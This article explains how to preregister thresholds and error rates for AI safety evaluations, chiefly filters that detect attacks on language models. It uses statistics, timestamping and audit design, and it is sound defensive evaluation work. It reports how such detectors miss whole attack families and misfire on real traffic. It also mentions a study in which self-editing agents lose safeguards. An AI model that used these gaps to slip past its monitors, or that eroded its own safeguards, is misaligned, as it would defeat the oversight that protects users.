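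The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test accuracy came out lower than expected. Half described going back to the test data, for example by changing the model's settings and testing again, which would bias the result unless they disclosed it. Minutes earlier, they had used a procedure designed to prevent this. Five of the six students still saw value in preregistration.

The study shows that the forms catch some vague decisions, and that researchers can fill in the forms without understanding them. It had no comparison group, so it can't show that the forms make published results more accurate. Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, writes in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that the procedure is "still an honor system". A researcher could lie about having seen the test data, and a reader would have no way to check.

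Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, call for mandatory preregistration in AI research, arguing that policymakers can't tell which findings to rely on. They add that AI conferences and journals don't require it, and that the NeurIPS workshops drew few submissions compared with the main conference. Most of their evidence comes from replication failures in economics, cancer biology and psychology. They also note that researchers who preregister report more stress and longer projects, but on the whole recommend it. Vaccaro (2026) argues for preregistering experiments on AI agents.

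Exposing unpublished results is a better reason to mandate registration than keeping analysis honest. Because nearly every clinical trial is now in a register, outsiders can see which trials never had their results published, as Bastian explains in PLOS Blogs. Voluntary registration by a few careful teams can't reveal what everyone else left out. A register of AI evals could expose missing results in the same way, but only if developers had to enter each eval before running it. The psychiatry journals had a similar rule, and many authors still registered late. Developers could break such a rule more easily, because a private run has no patients or enrolment dates to check the registration against.

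Some AI safety researchers already preregister. Gringras, for example, preregistered a two-point equivalence margin. Neither Hofman and colleagues nor Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams report how many safety evals have been preregistered. The comparisons of results described above all come from medicine, psychology and economics, so they don't measure how preregistration affects claims about AI safety.

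To measure what preregistration changes in AI safety claims, researchers could take classifiers with and without a dated plan, rerun them at their published thresholds, and compare the false positive rates with the ones the developers reported. This would be more useful than comparing the share of positive results, because a developer may want a high score on a test of refusals and a low one on a test of dangerous abilities, so "positive" has no fixed meaning. Judging by Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, a dated plan should keep the false positive rate near its target on new prompts from the same source. It will do the same for real users' prompts only if the plan also names the right calibration data.

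## How to fix a threshold before testing

A one-page plan can prevent a late choice of threshold, though some of its entries require arithmetic. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a filter "catches at least 90% of attacks at no more than 1% FPR". Scores for harmless prompts and attacks are both normally distributed with equal spread, and the average attack scores four standard deviations higher than the average harmless prompt. The developer doesn't yet know that this filter meets the claim, catching 95% of attacks at an FPR of exactly 1%.

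### Write the claim and choose the level

Nobody could refute the claim as worded, because it doesn't specify which attacks or harmless prompts it covers, whether the FPR is per prompt or per conversation, or how confident the developer is. A testable version would specify the filter's version, the source and dates of the harmless prompts, the set of attacks, and a confidence level, here 95% for each half of the claim.

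Next, the developer decides which error rate to hold fixed. Usually one of them has a hard limit. If a product receives a million harmless prompts a day and its reviewers can check 10,000 flagged ones, the FPR can't go above 1%. In tumour detection, the example in scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, doctors most want to avoid missing a patient, so they might fix the TPR and measure the FPR.

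Without a hard limit, the developer can work from costs. The average cost per prompt is

C = c_FP × (1 − π) × FPR + c_FN × π × (1 − TPR)

where π is the share of prompts that are attacks, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed attack. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, an FPR of 1% is the cheapest level for this filter when a missed attack costs as much as about 2,700 false alarms. If a miss costs only 1,000 false alarms, the cheapest FPR is 0.5%, and if it costs 10,000, it is 2.3%. Nobody knows these costs precisely, but anyone who picks 1% is implying some figure. Writing it down early lets other people dispute it before they know which level would flatter the filter.

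If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the developer should flag any prompt that scores above c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN is the cost of a miss. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the prompts scored 0.3 really are attacks. *Threshold selection*, a guide for the Python package eval_toolkit, uses a formula that also includes π, the share of cases that are positive. Calibrated scores already reflect π, so the formula counts it twice. In the guide's example, 30% of cases are positive and a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. The formula gives a threshold of 0.54 instead of 0.33.

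### Separate the data

scikit-learn warns against tuning a threshold on the data that trained the classifier. With the test set, that makes three sets of data. The developer should split them by user or by date, because one person's prompts resemble each other and a random split would put some of them on both sides. The calibration prompts should come from the traffic the filter will actually see.

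Researchers should also check the labels before scoring any prompts. An attack mislabelled as harmless will probably get a high score, and the high scores among prompts labelled harmless set the threshold. Removing such prompts after seeing that they raise the threshold would be a post hoc choice, even if every removal were correct.

### How many harmless prompts

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives an exact rule for keeping an FPR under a limit. Suppose exactly 1% of all harmless prompts score above s. The developer doesn't know s, but the true FPR is above 1% only if the threshold is below s.

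If the threshold is the highest of n calibration scores, it falls below s only when all n scores do. As in the calculation behind Gao's minimum of 59, this gives

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

so the developer needs 299 prompts.

A larger sample lets the developer leave some scores above the threshold. If c scores lie above it, the threshold falls below s only when at most c of the n scores exceed s. The number that exceed s follows a binomial distribution, so the condition is

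Σ_{j=0}^{c} C(n, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(n−j) ≤ 0.05

With 10,000 prompts, the sum is about 0.046 at c = 83 and 0.057 at c = 84, so at most 83 may lie above the threshold. The last two columns below give the median result for the hypothetical filter.

| Harmless prompts | Most that may lie above the threshold | True FPR | Attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 299 | 0 | 0.23% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.47% | 92% |
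| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 95% |

All three thresholds come with the same guarantee, but a smaller sample requires a larger safety margin, so the filter catches fewer attacks. With 299 prompts, the filter would probably catch fewer than 90% of attacks, and the developer would fail to prove a claim that the filter would meet with a better-placed threshold.

The obvious alternative is to leave exactly 1% of the calibration scores above the threshold, 100 in this case. Tong and colleagues simulated that approach on 1,000 data sets with a 5% limit, and the true FPR was within the limit only about half the time. Cross-validation did no better. (Anyone checking the paper's sample sizes should know that it swaps two of them. A 10% limit at 95% confidence takes 29 cases, and a 5% limit at 90% confidence takes 45.)

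Label errors matter most in the smallest sample, where a single mislabelled attack can determine the threshold. Among 10,000 prompts, 20 mislabelled attacks with high scores would take up 20 of the 83 places above the threshold. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that such errors make the rule stricter than necessary and gives a corrected version that sets a lower threshold.

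### How many attacks

The same reasoning applies to the other half of the claim. If the filter caught only 90% of attacks, it would catch all of n independent attacks with probability 0.9^n, which drops below 5% at n = 29. But most good filters would also fail a 29-attack test that allows no misses.

| Attacks tested | Most misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true TPR is 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
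| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 100 | 4 | 44% |
| 200 | 12 | 80% |
| 300 | 21 | 95% |

A filter with a true TPR of 90% or less passes any of these tests less than 5% of the time. The developer in the example chooses 300 attacks. Each has to be a different request, because rewordings of one request tend to succeed or fail together.

A pooled detection rate can also hide an attack family that the filter misses entirely. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on Llama-2, the four detectors that read the model's internal signals caught no prompts from the family whose detection rate had jumped so sharply, while the perplexity filter caught all of them. If the developer means that the filter catches 90% of attacks in every family, each family needs at least 29 independent attacks.

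Each half of the claim has a 5% risk of error, so the risk that at least one half is wrong can be nearly 10%. A developer who wants 95% confidence in the whole claim can allow each half a 2.5% risk, which raises the minimums to 368 harmless prompts and 36 attacks.

### Commit to a rule and record it

The developer can't register a numerical threshold before scoring the calibration prompts, but a rule works just as well. "Flag every prompt that scores above the 84th-highest score in the calibration file" leaves exactly one possible threshold if nobody can change the file or the filter. The registration might look like this:

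| Entry | What the developer writes |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | TPR of at least 90%, FPR of at most 1%, each with 95% confidence |
| Reason for 1% | Reviewers can check 10,000 of a million harmless prompts a day |
| Filter | Version number and hash of the model file |
| Calibration data | 10,000 harmless prompts from October's users, with the file's hash |
| Threshold | The 84th-highest calibration score; flag only scores above it |
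| Test data | 300 attacks, each a different request; 5,000 harmless prompts from November |
| Pass mark | At most 21 missed attacks |
| Errors | A prompt that the filter fails to score counts as not flagged |
| Attempts | One |
| Also reported | The whole curve, and the TPR for each family |

The "errors" entry matters because the treatment of unreadable answers reversed one of Gringras's results. If several analyses are defensible, the developer can register a specification curve as a secondary result.

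*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) offers the most complete template so far for AI evaluations. It has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, the evaluator submits the goals, the criteria for success, the chosen methods and the analysis plan to a time-stamped repository. At the end of the sixth, they add the final report and explain every departure from the plan. The registration can be private, which suits a company that doesn't want to publish its attack prompts.

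Evaluators may adjust the protocol after a pilot, or revise the analysis plan after a first look at the data, as long as they record the reason. Revising a threshold after seeing the data is the problem that fixing it in advance is meant to prevent, so the final report should label any such threshold as post hoc. The final test should also exclude pilot prompts. Carro and colleagues work through six cases, but five are existing studies that they fitted to the template afterwards and the sixth is hypothetical, so the cases don't show whether the protocol improves results. They advise against using the protocol for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled criteria.

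### What a hash proves

Researchers can register a plan on a public site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which records the date and can keep the plan private for a while. Many AI researchers hash the plan instead. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. They can publish the string while keeping the file secret, then release the file later so others can check that it matches.

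The PRML format works this way. According to the page for its software, falsify, the hashed file records the metric, the threshold, whether the result must lie above or below it, the random seed and a hash of the data set. An adapter connects PRML to Inspect, the eval framework of the UK's AI Security Institute. falsify-inspect's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* says that an ordinary eval log records what happened in a run but not what anyone committed to beforehand.

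A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. As *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes, it doesn't prove when that was. The date has to come from somewhere else, and recent AI papers vary in how good their evidence is:

- The registrations for *LuthorSQL* (2026) sat in a private repository, with dates from the researchers' own records. They disclose that they first committed one registration and one set of predictions together with the results, and plan to use an outside registry in future.
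- *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes its own registration as self-asserted, because no neutral service attested the date.
- For *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), the researchers used OpenTimestamps, a service that anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. A block proves that the file existed by a certain time. For three steps of the study, the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the order rests on the researchers' logs.
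- In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the logs of the runs name the version of the instrument that each run used. Faking the order would mean fabricating hours of model output.

Recording a plan also doesn't force anyone to follow it. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) had a program to block publication of any result without an earlier registration, but the program was never connected.

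Plans sometimes change for good reasons, and hashes can keep those changes visible. The developer writes each amendment as a new file that contains the hash of the previous version. If anyone later edits an old version, its hash will no longer match the one in the next file. A developer could still keep two chains of files and show only the better one, or drop the latest amendment, so they should publish each new hash as soon as they create it.

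### Private runs

No hash or timestamp can show that a developer didn't run the test before registering. Three arrangements make that harder or less useful.

One way to fix a threshold is to register it before the system exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested 14 existing models, then on 25 March 2026 registered its data sets, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds, along with a rule for which future models would count. Six models released later met that rule, and nobody outside the companies that made them could have tried the analysis on them in March. A developer could likewise register the threshold rule for its next filter before training the filter.

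Another way to fix a threshold before testing is to let a third party hold the test set. The developer hands over the filter and its threshold, and the third party runs the attacks. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the US standards institute NIST has begun a programme of this kind, in which developers submit models for testing on data sets kept out of training. The arrangement is weaker if the developer decides what becomes public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information.

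The remaining option is to count every attempt against an error budget set in advance. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) does this in its protocol for auditing AI research agents, where every audit that starts uses up part of the budget, even if nobody finishes it. A developer who wants up to five attempts at the 90% claim, each on new attacks, could allow a 1% chance of error for each. With 300 attacks per attempt, the maximum number of misses allowed would fall from 21 to 18. This works only if someone else can see when an attempt starts.

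### The test, and then different traffic

The developer now runs the test once. With the threshold at the 84th-highest of 10,000 scores, the hypothetical filter would typically miss about 16 of the 300 attacks and flag about 42 of the 5,000 harmless prompts. Sixteen misses would meet the pass mark and support a TPR of at least 92% with 95% confidence.

Suppose, though, that the developer had calibrated on a curated set of instructions, and that real users' harmless prompts score half a standard deviation higher. Every step above would still be correct for the curated prompts, but on real traffic the FPR would be 2.9%, and reviewers who can check 10,000 prompts a day would receive 29,000. The filter would still catch 95% of attacks, so the detection rate, which people are most likely to quote, would not reveal the problem.

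Recalibrating on real users' prompts brings the typical FPR back to 0.84% but lowers the TPR to 87%. The filter would then miss about 40 of the 300 attacks and almost certainly fail. The claim is therefore true of this filter for only one of the two kinds of traffic, so the registration has to name the source of the calibration prompts.

Existing detectors are much further from meeting the claim. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated detectors for a 1% FPR on about 1,000 prompts from real users. On new prompts, the measured FPR exceeded 1% for 7 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. They used the ordinary quantile, which leaves about ten of 1,000 scores above the threshold, while the exact rule allows four. Even with this looser threshold, no detector based on internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts carried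 over to another better than thresholds set on curated prompts did, though not perfectly.

### Report what changed

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) is an example of honest reporting in a study with several rounds. Liu and Long studied AI agents that rewrite their own instructions and keep an edit only if it passes a test. Before each round, they froze and hashed their predictions and the code that would score them. Of the 177 predictions they registered, 113 came true, 9 came partly true, 49 failed and 6 could not be scored.

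Because the code was frozen, the results could not be interpreted generously. For example, one prediction was that a certain kind of test would keep every agent's safeguards working, with an average safety margin of at least 1.5. The safety margin is the number of further safeguards an agent could lose before doing harm. Every agent stayed protected, but the average margin was 1.33, so the prediction counts as failed. Someone choosing the threshold afterwards could easily have picked 1.3, and the prediction would have passed.

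So and colleagues also mark the predictions that they froze after seeing related outcomes. They froze one set after a first run with faulty software. Of the predictions that could be scored, 66% held overall and 64% of the blind ones held, so including the late ones hardly changed the rate. Readers can make that comparison only because the researchers kept the two groups separate.

### If someone has already seen the data

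If developers have already seen how many attacks the filter catches at several thresholds, the best remedy is to fix one threshold now and test it on 300 new attacks. They can still use the old attacks for development. If they have seen only the filter's scores on harmless inputs, the old attacks still provide a fair test.

When new attacks are too hard to get, the developer can use cross-fitting. Like the cross-validation described earlier, it applies the threshold rule in rounds, so that no case is tested against a threshold it helped to choose. It also shares cross-validation's drawback of evaluating the rule rather than the particular threshold the developer will deploy. Cross-fitting doesn't guarantee that the FPR will stay within the limit either, given how often Tong and colleagues' cross-validated thresholds exceeded it.

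A bootstrap shows how much the choice of threshold adds to the uncertainty. The developer draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, picks a threshold by the same rule, and measures the TPR and FPR on the cases left out of the draw, usually about 37% of them. After a thousand draws, the spread of the results gives an interval. According to eval_toolkit, intervals that include the choice of threshold are often 1.5 to 2 times as wide as those that keep it fixed. The guide recommends the wider intervals when the deployed system will re-choose its threshold on each new batch of data, and the narrower ones otherwise. But if someone picked the fixed threshold from the same data, the narrower interval leaves out the uncertainty from that choice.

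The guide's code example chooses each threshold and measures F1 on the same 200 cases, although the guide warns against this a few paragraphs later. This tends to inflate F1, and a wider interval doesn't correct that by itself. Measuring F1 on the left-out cases avoids the inflation.

Both methods repeat only the steps the computer performed. If the developer chose an FPR of 1% over 0.5% because the TPR looked better at 1%, every resample uses that choice too. To account for it, the developer would have to include the choice of FPR level in the rule, or use the grid corrections and e-values described earlier, which also require some decisions in advance.

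### Signs of a late threshold

A reviewer usually sees only the finished paper. Each sign below has an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to ask the researchers about it, not to accuse them.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The FPR on the test set equals the target exactly | Luck | Separate counts of false alarms for calibration and test data |
| The paper gives a threshold but no rule for it | Careless reporting | The rule and the data it used |
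| The only FPR reported is an unusual one, such as 2% | A real limit on reviewers' time | Results at 0.1%, 1% and 5% |
| The threshold differs between benchmarks | Separate products | Results at one threshold throughout |
| The TPR rises steeply just before the chosen FPR | Luck | The whole curve, and results for other calibration samples |
| The registration and the results first appear together | Poor record-keeping | An outside timestamp, or logs that name the registered version |
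| A rival system runs at a threshold from an earlier study | Convenience | The rival's FPR on the same data |

If a filter has a true false positive rate of 1%, the chance of exactly 50 false alarms in 5,000 new prompts is about 6%. One such result means little, but three in the same paper would suggest that the researchers set the thresholds on the test data.

The audit of Singapore's case studies showed that threshold rules are missing very often, so a missing rule is weak evidence about any one team. An odd-looking threshold such as 0.6183 isn't suspicious either, because a quantile rule nearly always produces one. A round number like 0.65 needs more explanation, since somebody must have picked it.

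*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) is an example of the last sign. The researchers calibrated their own alarm to a 5% limit but took the thresholds for two competing alarms from earlier experiments. One competitor raised false alarms on 10.3% of one group of validation streams, about twice the limit. The researchers disclose this in an appendix and state that they didn't compare the systems at equal false-alarm rates. A reviewer who read only the main results would have to ask for each system's rate to learn this.
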